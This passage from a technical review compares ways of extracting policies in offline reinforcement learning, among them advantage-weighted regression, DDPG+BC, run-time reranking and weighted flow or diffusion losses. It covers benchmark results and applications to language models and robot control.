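Zhou and colleagues chose AWR for their goal-reaching experiments because it avoids querying the critic about unfamiliar actions. The robot may still take unfamiliar actions, because the convex hull of the dataset's actions includes some that are not in the data, such as the midpoint between hooking a handle from the left and hooking it from the right. Part of the problem is the shape of the policy. In this study, AWR and DDPG+BC both trained Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation of 1, which forces AWR to average the actions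 it imitates.

Another reason is that at a sharp temperature a few examples carry most of the weight, so AWR's effective sample is small. On the smallest ant-maze dataset, which has 100,000 steps, AWR with lambda = 1/3 overfitted severely. DDPG+BC, which does not weight examples, overfitted less.

Concentrated weights are not always harmful. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained AWR policies on four kinds of goal-reaching critic and measured the effective sample fraction. On Scene, a task with several objects to manipulate, GCIQL (IQL's critic with a goal as extra input) gave the most concentrated weights, with an effective fraction of 13% and 56% of the weight on the top 5% of examples. It also had the highest success rate of the four, 87%. On a medium-sized ant maze, the contrastive critic did better at settings with a lower effective fraction (correlation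 -0.86). Concentration helps if the critic picks the right examples and enough of them remain. An effective fraction of 13% leaves 130,000 examples in a dataset of a million steps, but only 13,000 in a dataset of 100,000.

The remaining reason is that every AWR weight is positive, so training can raise the likelihood of every recorded action, good or bad. In theory, raising the probability of a good action lowers the probability of the others in the same state. But when states are continuous, most occur only once in the data. If a is the only action recorded in a state, the squared error w × (a - m)^2 is smallest at m = a for any positive weight w. A network flexible enough to fit every state separately would therefore memorise the data, and the weights would have no effect. DDPG+BC would still move the action to a + slope/b, because the critic's slope applies even in a state that occurs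 once.

AWR therefore depends on the network blending the actions of similar states, and long training of a flexible network weakens that blending. Park and colleagues present the memorisation argument as a theoretical possibility. Real networks do not revert completely to plain cloning, since AWR beats it on most benchmarks. The overfitting on the small ant-maze dataset fits both the memorisation argument and the one about concentrated weights, and the experiments do not separate them. One could test this by using nearly equal weights, which removes the concentration, and checking whether the policy still drifts towards cloning as training continues.

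### Where weighted regression holds up

Park and colleagues advise readers to "always use" a constrained policy gradient such as DDPG+BC, but in an appendix they limit the finding to continuous actions. DDPG+BC has no straightforward definition for discrete actions, such as the choice of a word or a button, because Q has no gradient with respect to a discrete action. AWR works unchanged because it needs only the log-probability of the recorded action. However, a learner that can score every discrete action may act on Q directly instead of using a separate policy.

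DDPG+BC also needs a critic that takes the action as an input. GCIVL learns only V, which is enough for AWR but not for DDPG+BC. QRL learns a distance between states, so DDPG+BC can use it only with an added model that predicts the result of an action.

Töpperwien and colleagues compared the two extraction methods on a medium ant maze and on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a block. They sampled 64 combinations of learning rate and constraint strength for each method. The table lists the success rate of the best combination.

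| Task | Critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Training steps for DDPG+BC, relative to AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | GCIQL | 70% | 82% | Same |
| Ant maze | Contrastive | 83% | 99% | 3.5 times |
| Ant maze | QRL | 84% | 58% | 2.1 times |
| Ant maze | GCIVL | 74% | Not possible | |
| Cube | GCIQL | 77% | 92% | 14% fewer |
| Cube | Contrastive | 28% | 35% | Over 3 times |
| Cube | QRL | 18% | 12% | More |
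| Cube | GCIVL | 91% | Not possible | |

With GCIQL, DDPG+BC did better than AWR without extra training, which confirms the 2024 result. DDPG+BC's gain in the maze with the contrastive critic is harder to interpret because it trained for longer than AWR. On Cube, DDPG+BC still reached higher peak success with that critic when it trained for fewer steps than AWR. With QRL, AWR clearly did better. Töpperwien and colleagues suspect that DDPG+BC did worse there because its gradient has to pass through the learned model.

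On Cube, AWR with GCIVL's critic reached 91%, close to DDPG+BC's best result of 92%. Replacing AWR with DDPG+BC in GCIQL adds 15 points, and keeping AWR but switching to GCIVL's simpler critic adds almost as much. Extraction methods are therefore hard to rank without specifying the critic.

Whether DDPG+BC is easier to tune than AWR depends on the task. In the ant maze with GCIQL, success averaged over all 64 settings was 34% with AWR and 56% with DDPG+BC. On Cube, DDPG+BC had a slightly lower average (49% versus 53%) but a higher peak. In AWR runs, success varied much more with the learning rate than with the temperature. Although the searched ranges differ, this suggests that a badly chosen temperature is unlikely to explain most of AWR's failures.

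The slope of Q can also mislead when values change abruptly. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) describes a two-level method in which the upper policy chooses a subgoal, which is itself a state. For choosing subgoals, best-of-N sampling beat DDPG+BC and a second gradient-based method, especially on puzzles whose state includes buttons that are either on or off. A half-pressed button has no meaning in these puzzles, so the slope of Q towards "slightly more on" carries little information. The comparison did not include AWR, but AWR, like sampling, does not use the slope.

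### Regression towards improved actions

If the recorded actions limit AWR, one remedy is to improve the actions before imitating them. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call their version ANQ. A helper network takes a recorded state and action and outputs a small change, delta, that raises Q(s, a + delta). A penalty keeps delta small, and the penalty grows with exp(A), so good actions barely move while poor ones can move further. The final policy then regresses towards a + delta with weights

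exp([Q(s, a + delta) - V(s)] / lambda)

In the throttle example, if an action with advantage A can move by at most 0.2 exp(-A), the settings -0.4, 0 and 0.4 become -0.10, 0.20 and 0.53. Weighted regression at lambda = 0.1 then gives 0.52, which is beyond the recorded range. In DDPG+BC the policy itself follows the critic's slope. Here the helper network follows it, starting from a recorded action each time, so it is less able to move far from the data.

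On the fifteen D4RL locomotion datasets, ANQ averaged 80, compared with 69 for IQL and 77 for STR, the support-constrained method that repeats AWR's update. On the two large AntMaze tasks, ANQ averaged 56, compared with 44 for IQL and 45 for STR, but STR beat ANQ on the two medium mazes, 85 to 77.

Mao and colleagues ran an ablation on the twelve locomotion datasets that contain no pure expert data. Setting delta to zero turns ANQ into IQL, which averaged 60. Replacing the helper network with random noise averaged 55, and the full method averaged 73. So the gain comes from moving actions in a good direction rather than from adding noise to them. The gain was largest on poor data. The score rose from 8 to 31 on Hopper's random dataset, but only from 110 to 112 on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset.

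This is weaker evidence about extraction than the frozen-critic experiments, because ANQ also trains V on the improved actions. The ablation therefore removes the changes to the values and the regression targets together. ANQ also lacks AWR's guarantee of never querying the critic away from the data. When Mao and colleagues loosened the penalty too far, the value estimates diverged in some runs.

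### Consulting the critic at run time

AWR uses the critic during training and then discards it. Park and colleagues tested what happens if the robot keeps it. After training policies with IQL and AWR, they shifted each action a little way up the critic's slope just before the robot took it:

a ← a + beta × (slope of Q at a)

This one-line change improved scores on many of the eight tasks, often by a lot, and often beat best-of-N sampling. AWR had trained the policy with the same critic, so the critic contained useful information that the policy had not learned through the weights.

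They trace part of the benefit to unfamiliar states. When they let policies trained offline continue learning by practice on six tasks, the policies' errors often stayed flat on states from the dataset but fell on the states that the policies themselves visited. A correction at run time acts on exactly those states, while AWR never trains on them.

By 2026, some researchers no longer counted AWR among the default choices. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists DDPG+BC and best-of-N sampling as the two standard techniques and chooses between them by environment. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that offline learners should not improve the policy during training, because the improved policy collects no new data and training it on the critic's estimates can only add the critic's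 errors to it. They instead train a policy once by behaviour cloning, freeze it, train a critic separately, and use the critic to choose among N sampled actions at run time.

They tested this on 30 goal-reaching tasks in six OGBench environments. The cloned policy was a flow model, a generative network that can represent several distinct good actions in the same state. The table shows success rates.

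| Environment | Cloning alone | IQL, policy trained with the critic | Clone reranked by IQL critic | Clone reranked by Q-learning critic | Contrastive critic, policy trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 25% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 88% |
| Medium humanoid maze | 7% | 19% | 50% | 33% | 69% |
| Ant football | 15% | 78% | 93% | 89% | 36% |
| Two cubes | 6% | 67% | 79% | 61% | 37% |
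| Scene | 31% | 64% | 71% | 58% | 26% |
| Button puzzle | 1% | 28% | 84% | 87% | 0% |

With IQL's critic, reranking raised the average from 48% to 68%. Lin and colleagues do not describe the IQL policy in the second column as weighted regression, so the gap measures the benefit of reranking over critic-guided training, not over AWR specifically. They also chose N separately for each task using the same scores they report, which somewhat inflates reranking's scores. On the puzzle, a fixed N of 16 gives 78% instead of 84%.

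Reranking did best in some environments, but on both mazes a policy trained directly with the contrastive critic beat every reranker. The best reranker, which used a third kind of critic, reached 49% and 61%. Even plain Q-learning produced a useful critic in most environments, presumably because the critic had to rank only actions that the clone proposed. But on the humanoid maze, it failed completely on three of the five tasks.

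An ablation on the puzzle tested whether the improvement came from using the critic at run time or from keeping it out of training. The IQL policy trained with the critic scored 32% when it acted alone and up to 72% when the critic also chose among its samples. The frozen clone, reranked in the same way, reached 78%, a difference within the variation between seeds. Most of the gain therefore came from using the critic at run time. With only two samples per step, the critic-trained policy scored 64% and the clone 32%, because more of the critic-trained policy's samples were good to begin with. This suggests that a policy trained by AWR could also supply the samples that the critic chooses among.

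When Töpperwien and colleagues reranked samples from AWR policies on Cube, the best success rate was 6% with GCIQL's critic, compared with 77% for AWR alone. The test was small, but it shows that a critic good enough to weight recorded actions may still rank new samples badly.

Lin and colleagues also measured how far training moves a policy from the clone. In ant football, they marked the region containing 95% of the clone's actions and counted how many of each trained policy's actions fell outside it. The share outside was 7% for a policy trained by cloning, 17% for one trained by following the slope of Q, and 31% for one trained with exponential advantage weights. They read this as evidence that critic errors push policies off the data. That reading is doubtful for the weighted policy, because AWR is supposed to favour good actions that the operators rarely took, and a rare recorded action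 can easily lie outside a region drawn around the common ones. Lin and colleagues note that the test, which uses a two-dimensional projection of the actions, does not formally identify out-of-distribution actions.

Reranking adds little time when the networks are small. On the two-cube task, it raised the time per decision from 0.3 to about 0.5 milliseconds. Success was highest with four candidates, at 77%, and fell to 62% with 32, because a larger set is more likely to include an action that the critic overrates.

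The main limit, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, is that reranking can only pick from the actions the clone proposes. If 1% of drivers merge well, 16 samples include a good merge only 15% of the time. Reranking also uses only the order of the critic's scores, not the size of the differences between them. The reward scale that complicates AWR's temperature therefore doesn't affect it, but a small critic error can make it strongly favor the wrong action. In the earlier red-light example, where the critic wrongly scores running the light higher, best-of-16 runs it 81% of the time, against 58% for AWR's target policy at lambda = 0.2.

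## Training diffusion and flow policies with weights

Many of the AWR policies in these comparisons were Gaussian, so their weakness may partly come from the shape of the policy rather than the weights. A Gaussian has a single peak, which can fall between two good actions, as in the earlier example of hooking a handle from the left or the right.

### Averaging two good actions

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle. A steering command of -1 passes it on the left, +1 passes it on the right, and 0 hits it. Half the recorded drivers went left, half went right, and both routes are equally good. Every advantage is zero, so every weight is 1 at any temperature, and a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread centers on the average command, 0. Letting the network learn the spread barely helps. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its most likely command is still 0, and 38%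 of its commands lie within 0.5 of that.

A low temperature can hide the problem if one route is better, but no temperature helps if the routes are equally good. If going right is worth 1 more than going left, the target policy goes right 73% of the time at lambda = 1, and the fitted mean is 0.46. At lambda = 0.25, it goes right 98% of the time, and the mean is 0.96.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) includes a small test of this kind, in which a car starts midway between two end points and earns a reward for reaching either one. Under policies with a single peak, the car stayed where it started. A critic that bootstraps from such a policy learns from its own value estimates for actions that are not in the dataset.

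### Weighting a latent-variable model

A mixture of several Gaussians can put one peak on each route, and AWR works with it unchanged because the mixture's likelihood has a simple formula. In 2022, *LAPO* (Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues) showed that a mixture solves only part of the problem when good actions are rare. Its method, latent-variable advantage-weighted policy optimization, uses a decoder, a network that turns the state and a random vector z into an action, so some values of z can lead left and others right.

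The likelihood of an action under this model is an average over all values of z, which is too expensive to compute. LAPO therefore maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, multiplied by the usual weight:

exp(A/lambda) × [average of ln p(a|s,z) - beta × KL(q(z|s,a) || p(z))]

Here p(a|s,z) is the decoder, p(z) is a standard normal distribution, and q is a network that infers which values of z could have produced the recorded action. At beta = 1 the bracket is the standard bound. LAPO then trains a second policy to choose the z whose decoded action has the highest Q, and keeps z within a fixed range so that the decoder produces actions similar to those in the data.

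The demonstration was an obstacle task in which going left gives a reward of 1, going right gives 10, and anything in between gives 0. The data contained both routes, but fewer examples of going right.

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, trained by AWAC | 2.43 |
| Mixture of Gaussians, trained by AWAC | 4.39 |
| Unweighted latent model, with a policy choosing z | 1.00 |
| LAPO's weighted latent model, with z drawn at random | 4.24 |
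| LAPO, with a policy choosing z | 10.00 |

The mixture avoids the obstacle, but judging by its return, it goes right only about 38% of the time. The unweighted latent model almost never produces a right turn, so the policy choosing z can do no better than going left. Weighting makes the rare right turn available, and the policy can then find it by following the critic's gradient. Across simulated benchmarks, LAPO scored 49% higher on average than the next best method on mixed datasets, and 8% higher on narrow ones.

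### From noise to an action

Diffusion and flow policies also start from random numbers, but they turn them into an action over several small steps, which lets them represent more complicated distributions. Training a flow policy takes three steps for each recorded pair (s,a):

1. Draw random noise z from a bell curve and a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Mix the noise and the action: x_t = (1 - t) z + t a.
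3. Train a network v(x_t, t, s) by squared error to predict a - z, the direction from the noise to the action.

To act, the policy draws fresh noise and moves it in the predicted direction K times, each time by 1/K of the prediction. The result is the action.

Squared error still makes the network predict an average, but only over the actions that a given noisy point could be moving towards. In the steering example, a point at x = 0.4 halfway through the process is about five times as likely to be moving towards +1 as towards -1. The average destination is 0.66, so the predicted velocity is (0.66 - 0.4)/0.5 = 0.53, to the right. The destination becomes more certain later in the process. If the network is exact, noise above zero ends at +1 and noise below zero ends at -1, so the car misses the obstacle.

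A diffusion policy works similarly. Training adds a varying amount of noise to each recorded action, and the network learns to predict the noise. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, put the number of network evaluations per action at 5 to 100, compared with one for a Gaussian policy. Flow policies usually need fewer steps because their paths are straighter.

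AWR's loss contains ln pi(a|s), but diffusion and flow policies don't output probabilities. Computing ln pi(a|s) for a flow policy means following the path from the recorded action back to its starting noise while adding up how much the flow squeezes or spreads nearby points. Training would also have to pass gradients back through every step of that calculation. Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) note in *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* that this makes training unstable.

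### The weighted flow loss

The remedy is to leave out the likelihood and apply the weight directly to the squared error:

exp(A(s,a)/lambda) × || v(x_t, t, s) - (a - z) ||^2

The weight depends only on the recorded action, so it is the same at every time t. Diffusion policies apply the same weight to their noise-prediction error. If right turns in the steering example have weight 4 and left turns weight 1, the odds that the point at x = 0.4 is heading right rise from 5 to 20, and the velocity there rises from 0.53 to 1.01. The 80% of starting noise above -0.84 now ends at +1, which matches the target policy's share of right turns.

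Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this agreement is general. They write down the velocity field that carries noise to the target policy, and show that the weighted loss has the same gradient as a loss that measures the distance to that field directly. This holds because averaging over recorded actions with weights exp(A/lambda)/Z(s) gives the same result as averaging over actions drawn from pi*. Training then adds noise that does not depend on the weight, so the weighted loss equals the ordinary flow-matching loss on data from pi*.

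The result assumes a network with enough capacity and unlimited data. Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues prove a similar theorem for online learning, where the current policy takes the place of mu. The theorem requires a finite Z(s), a network that can represent the exact velocity field, and some regularity conditions. Under these assumptions, as in ordinary AWR, leaving out Z(s) does not change the ideal solution in any state.

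The sampling argument doesn't depend on the exponential. Any non-negative weight f(A) leads to a policy proportional to mu(a|s) f(A), and Frans and colleagues' proof shows that this policy is at least as good as mu if f never decreases. *FLOWRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy and benchmark of these methods, describes an online algorithm called GeMPO that accepts any monotone weight function, including those with negative values. Negative weights push the policy away from bad actions, but if the weights at some noisy point add up to less than zero, the network can reduce the loss without limit by predicting ever larger velocities. FPO++, another online method, had a related failure in the benchmark, occasionally collapsing because its objective was unbounded for actions with negative advantage.

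### What finite data allow

Park and colleagues' memorisation argument also applies to flow policies. If a is the only action recorded in state s, the velocity that minimises the weighted loss is (a - x_t)/(1 - t) at every noisy point. Following this velocity produces the recorded action, whatever its weight. A more flexible network makes this memorisation worse.

Suppose a dataset contains two almost identical states, one with a right turn of weight 4 and the other with a left turn of weight 1. A network that treats them as the same state goes right 80% of the time in both. A network flexible enough to tell them apart goes right in the first and left in the second, as it would under unweighted behaviour cloning. A direct test would vary the number of recorded actions per state in a task with a known target policy and measure how far the trained flow policy is from that target.

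QIPO, by Zhang and colleagues, partly avoids the problem by adding actions to each state. It clones the data with a flow or diffusion model and trains a critic. It then samples several actions per state from the model and trains the model on these and the recorded action, with weights proportional to exp(Q/lambda). Because the weights in each state sum to one, QIPO also restores the division by Z(s) that AWR drops.

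QIPO periodically draws new actions from the improved model and repeats the process. As with STR's repeated updates, four rounds at lambda = 1 with a fixed critic match one round at lambda = 0.25, but with much more even weights. In the three-action state, the effective sample fraction starts at 61% and rises in each round, compared with 12% for the single round. The drawback is that the critic must score actions that may not be in the data.

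### Changing only the actor loss

An experiment in *OGPO* by Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) comes closest to isolating the weighted flow loss. They train a flow policy by cloning, stop at a success rate of 50% or less, and then let the policy improve by practice on three simulated robot-arm tasks from the Robomimic suite: fitting a part onto a peg, hanging a tool, and passing an object between two arms.

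Off-policy generative policy optimization (OGPO) adds a little noise to each step of the chain that turns noise into an action. Each step then has a simple Gaussian probability, and multiplying these gives the likelihood of the whole chain. OGPO raises or lowers this likelihood in proportion to the advantage and limits the size of each update.

Patil and colleagues replaced this loss with several others while keeping the same replay data, critic training and advantage estimation method. They tuned the temperature separately for each task in the variants that used exponential weights.

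- The flow-matching loss with exponential weights failed on all the tasks.
- The chain likelihood with the same exponential weights did better, and better still when it ignored actions with negative advantage, but it did not reach full success at hanging the tool.
- The best version of OGPO beat both. Removing its negative advantages made little difference on the peg and tool tasks but hurt on the two-arm task, where the policy has to unlearn bad habits from cloning.

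Both weighted variants used exponential weights, so the weights alone cannot explain why the flow-matching version failed. Patil and colleagues attribute the failure to overly conservative updates. This is compatible with the proofs, which describe where training ends but not how quickly it gets there. When a policy trains on its own samples with positive weights, much of each update also reinforces what the policy already does.

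The experiment does not settle the offline question, because its advantages compare several actions that the policy itself samples in each state. This avoids the problem of having only one action per state. Slow improvement also matters more when a robot has to collect its own data than when it learns from a fixed dataset.

### Benchmark scores

The FLOWRL benchmark lists offline scores on D4RL. The table averages them over the nine locomotion datasets used earlier.

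| Method | How the critic shapes the policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | Exponential weights on a Gaussian policy | 77 |
| IDQL | Clones the data, then picks among samples at run time | 82 |
| Diffusion-QL | Passes the slope of Q back through all the steps | 86 |
| QIPO | Weighted flow matching | 86 |
| QGPO | Steers each step at run time | 87 |
| DAC | Adds the slope of Q to the diffusion target | 94 |
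| BDPO | Uses a critic's slope one step at a time | 95 |

QIPO beats the Gaussian policy by 9 points and trails the best gradient-based methods by about the same amount. Its score needs some caution because the FLOWRL paper took the scores for IDQL, QGPO and QIPO from the original papers, but reran the other methods and scored their final policies. *FlowQ* (2025) notes that evaluation protocols vary and that some papers report the best result during training, which inflates scores. QIPO also trains on its own samples, so its result is not a clean test of weighting recorded actions.

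On the ant mazes, Zhang and colleagues report no gain over steering or reranking. On the two large mazes, QIPO averaged 57 with a diffusion model and 44 with a flow model, compared with 66 for both QGPO and IDQL. The results varied widely between random seeds, with standard deviations of 11 to 29 points. QIPO acts faster than QGPO because it does not compute the critic's gradient at run time. An action took 27 milliseconds with the flow model, compared with 75 for QGPO.

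*DeFlow* (Mu and Zhang, 2026) includes a more direct competitor, FAWAC, which is AWAC with a flow policy. The table averages success rates over 50 OGBench tasks, half navigation and half manipulation.

| Method | Policy and use of the critic | Navigation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Gaussian, no critic | 3% | 3% |
| IQL | Gaussian | 20% | 27% |
| ReBRAC | Gaussian, follows the slope of Q | 26% | 36% |
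| FAWAC | Flow, exponential weights | 7% | 25% |
| FBRAC | Flow, slope of Q passed back through all steps | 24% | 33% |
| IFQL | Flow clone, best sample at run time | 27% | 33% |
| FQL | One-step copy of a flow clone, follows the slope of Q | 42% | 46% |
| DeFlow | Flow clone plus a small learned correction | 43% | 48% |

FAWAC beats cloning, so its weights help, but it scores below IQL with a Gaussian policy in both groups. On two-cube manipulation, FAWAC succeeds 5% of the time and DeFlow 40%. The comparison with IQL does not isolate the weighted loss, because the two methods train their critics differently. Still, ReBRAC beats FAWAC by 19 points on navigation even though its policy has only one peak, which suggests that a flexible policy cannot make up for a weak way of using the critic. The flexible policies do best when something else, such as the slope of Q, moves their actions beyond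 the recorded ones.

### Following the critic's slope

The direct way to use Q's slope is to generate an action, evaluate Q there, and pass the gradient back through every generation step to the network. *Q-Flow* (Doo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two-dimensional toy data shaped like spirals, where actions further along the curve earned more reward. FBRAC, which trains this way, reproduced the shape well under a strong cloning penalty but became unstable under a weak one. FQL, which avoids passing gradients through every step by copying the flow into a one-step network, was more stable but could not capture the shape.

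Their own method, Q-Flow, learns a value for each half-finished action, defined as the Q of the action it will become. It then adds the slope of that value to the flow-matching target:

(a - z) + (1/lambda) × slope of the value at x_t

Q-Flow trains without passing gradients through the whole sampling chain, and it beat the strongest existing methods on OGBench by an average of 10.6 percentage points. DeFlow also avoids this, but it does so by leaving the behavior-cloned flow policy unchanged and training a small network to shift each generated action toward higher Q-values. A penalty adjusts automatically to keep the average squared shift near a set target.

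Other methods leave the policy as it is and steer it at run time. QGPO adds the gradient of a learned value to each denoising step, and users can scale up this gradient to get a sharper policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result is then no longer the exact target policy. Suppose a noisy point leads equally often to actions with weights 1 and 4. Doubling the gradient there amounts to doubling the logarithm of the average weight, 2.5, which corresponds to a weight of 6.25. Halving the temperature squares each weight before averaging, which gives 8.5.

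DSRL, another method in the OGPO experiments, trains a second policy to choose the starting noise, much as LAPO's second policy chooses z. Patil and colleagues found that DSRL depended on the clone already covering good actions, and that it did poorly on kitchen tasks where the clone was weak.

Weighted matching is also at a disadvantage when actions have many dimensions, because it gives each whole action a single weight. In FLOWRL's online tests, a weighted method called SDAC fell further behind two gradient-based methods as the number of action dimensions grew. Yet SDAC and another weighted method, DPMD, had the best overall results on the standard online locomotion tasks. SDAC also kept improving as diffusion steps increased from 2 to 50, while DACER, which passes gradients back through the diffusion chain, got worse beyond five steps.

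## Tests on language models and physical robots

Language models should suit weighted regression well. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and ln pi(a|s) requires no extra computation. Methods that follow the slope of Q do not directly apply to discrete actions such as tokens. Weighted regression is harder to apply to large robot policies because many of them generate actions by flow matching, which gives no convenient likelihood.

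The simplest version treats a whole response as one action. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives each response a score R from a reward model and multiplies the loss on all its tokens by exp(R/lambda). It also describes training only on responses that score above a threshold. The exponentially weighted loss is reward-weighted regression, which has no baseline, so prompts whose typical responses score high count for more in training.

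### Shifting token probabilities at run time

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, found a way to use advantages on text without training on weights at all. Their method, ILQL, fine-tunes one copy of a language model by plain cloning. A further copy learns Q and V for every token with IQL's expectile loss. To write, the system adds A/lambda to the clone's log-probability for each possible next token and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

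pi(a|s) proportional to exp( ln mu(a|s) + A(s,a)/lambda )

This is AWR's target policy in log form. Because the vocabulary is finite, the rescaling can compute Z(s) exactly, whereas AWR avoids computing it. The user can also change lambda after training, while AWR would need a new training run for each value.

The drawback is that the critic must score every token, including tokens that never follow this text in the data. A cloned model gives nearly all of these unseen tokens a small positive probability. Suppose the clone gives an absurd token a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the critic overrates it by 1.5. At lambda = 0.1, the shift multiplies its probability by about 3.3 million before normalization, and the model writes it 97% of the time. Snell and colleagues therefore add a small loss from CQL that lowers the Q-values of unrecorded tokens relative to recorded ones.

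They compared this extraction method with AWR on the same value function. The task was a dialogue in which the model asks questions about a hidden image. The model loses a point for each turn in which the image cannot be predicted from the conversation, and two points whenever its partner answers yes or no. The recorded questioners asked many yes-or-no questions, so a good policy has to behave differently from them. The spread in the table shows how much the score varied across hyperparameter settings.

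| Method | Best score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | -10.85 | |
| Cloning only the best dialogues | -7.48 | 0.72 |
| One-step critic, used at run time | -5.91 | 0.35 |
| ILQL's critic, policy by GOLD (an off-policy gradient method) | -7.58 | 0.61 |
| ILQL's critic, policy by AWR | -5.96 | 2.82 |
| ILQL's critic, shifted probabilities | -5.57 | 0.46 |

At its best setting, AWR recovers more than 90% of ILQL's gain over cloning. The remaining difference, 0.39, is about as large as the benefit of ILQL's multi-step critic over the one-step critic. The two methods differ more in reliability, with AWR's scores varying about six times as much across settings as ILQL's. Snell and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients from a few large weights. That fits the small effective samples in the continuous-control experiments, though Snell and colleagues did not measure the weights directly.

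ILQL also did well at writing inoffensive replies to Reddit comments after training on four million comments, some of them toxic. A toxicity filter gave each reply 0 if it was clean, -5 if it was moderately toxic and -10 if it was toxic. ILQL scored 0.0, compared with -0.74 for a model fine-tuned only on clean comments and -3.51 for one fine-tuned on all of them. Keeping the toxic examples and learning their value therefore worked better than deleting them. However, the one-step critic also scored 0.0, so this task does not show a need for repeated improvement. Snell and colleagues did not run AWR on this task.

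A policy can also score perfectly on an automatic filter while producing little variety. ILQL trained to collect upvotes instead earned nearly the maximum reward, but it scored -5.00 on the toxicity filter with no variation. It seems to have written moderately toxic replies every time, perhaps much the same reply to every comment. The method also takes about twice as much computation to train as ordinary fine-tuning, since it uses three networks during training and two at run time.

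*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested ILQL on customer-service and booking conversations. The reward was 1 if an automatic measure judged the reply close in meaning to the human agent's, and 0 otherwise. ILQL's critic gave better results when it ranked complete replies from the cloned model than when it adjusted token probabilities during generation. In the image dialogue task of Snell and colleagues, by contrast, ranking complete utterances did worse than adjusting token probabilities and took about four times as long. Ranking may be less sensitive to a weak critic's errors because it chooses only among replies that are likely under the cloned model.

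Sodhi and colleagues also tested two methods without a critic. One fine-tuned on the replies with reward 1, and the other trained on all replies with the return as an extra input. These methods raised the average reward by 1.5% to 5% over the cloned model. Sodhi and colleagues point out that text has a tree structure, in which two different beginnings never lead to the same state, so there is little opportunity to stitch parts of different replies together. This also means that after a few words, almost every state in a text dataset occurs only once, so the memorisation problem described earlier could arise in weighted training on text too.

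### Weighting the pretraining data

AWR's loss performed poorly in its clearest test on text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, using an automatic score for each sentence or line of code. In the toxicity task, the reward was minus a classifier's probability that the sentence was toxic. Two other tasks penalised personal information, such as email addresses, and violations of Python's style guide.

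They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the scores:

- Filtering drops documents whose average reward is below a threshold.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens in low-scoring segments.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's loss by exp(R/lambda).
- AWR subtracts a value estimate from the segment's reward for each token, using a small extra output on the same network.
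- Conditional training puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each segment, trains on everything, and writes with the "good" marker at run time.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity of the text the model generated from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was also the only method that achieved one of the best trade-offs between unwanted content and general ability on all three tasks. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how closely the model's text distribution matched that of GPT-3, a much larger model. Filtering was the best or second best at removing unwanted content, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. Reward-weighted regression and AWR performed about equally poorly, removing only slightly more unwanted content than ordinary training while significantly reducing general ability.

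The target policy does not explain this. If 1% of sentences are toxic with a reward of -1 and the rest have a reward of 0, exact reweighting at lambda = 0.25 would cut the toxic share to about 0.02%. Part of the explanation may be that they chose each method's temperature based on both toxicity and similarity to GPT-3, and sharp weights are likely to reduce that similarity. They acknowledge that the similarity measure favours models trained on unweighted text, as GPT-3 was.

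AWR's token-level baseline may also have hurt its results. Once a sentence has turned offensive, the value estimate predicts a low reward, so the remaining words have an advantage near zero and keep a weight near 1. The model therefore still learns how to finish an offensive sentence. This credit assignment is sensible for a model that never starts such sentences, but less helpful for one that sometimes does. The baseline cannot be the only cause, because reward-weighted regression has no baseline and did no better.

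These language-model results are several years old. Snell and colleagues used GPT-2 small, Korbak and colleagues used the same architecture with 124 million parameters, and the largest model in the dialogue tests had 355 million. None of the tasks required the model to use tools or carry out long jobs, as language-model agents now do. The results are evidence of how the losses behave on small networks, but the ranking might change in a model large enough to represent the weighted target well.

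### Labelling actions instead of weighting them

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind conditional training to robots. It describes RECAP, a method developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence to improve a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The network has a 4-billion-parameter language backbone and an 860-million-parameter flow-matching part that generates the movements.

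RECAP's reward is -1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a successful episode, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. The value function therefore estimates the remaining time to success, and a likely failure gives a very low value. It trains on recorded returns without bootstrapping, as in the original AWR. During fine-tuning, the advantage of an action compares the value now with the value 50 steps later, which is one second on these robots:

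A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t)

Physical Intelligence's own account, *π*0.6* (2025), gives an example from making espresso. A robot that picks up the portafilter, the handled holder for the coffee grounds, at the wrong angle may not fail until it tries to insert it. A good value function drops at the bad grasp, so the grasp gets the low advantage.

RECAP turns this advantage into a line of text in the network's input, whereas AWR would turn it into a weight. The line is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The network trains on every example with its label, and at run time the input always contains the positive label.

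By Bayes' rule, the policy under the positive label is

pi(a|s, positive) = mu(a|s) × P(positive|s,a) / P(positive|s)

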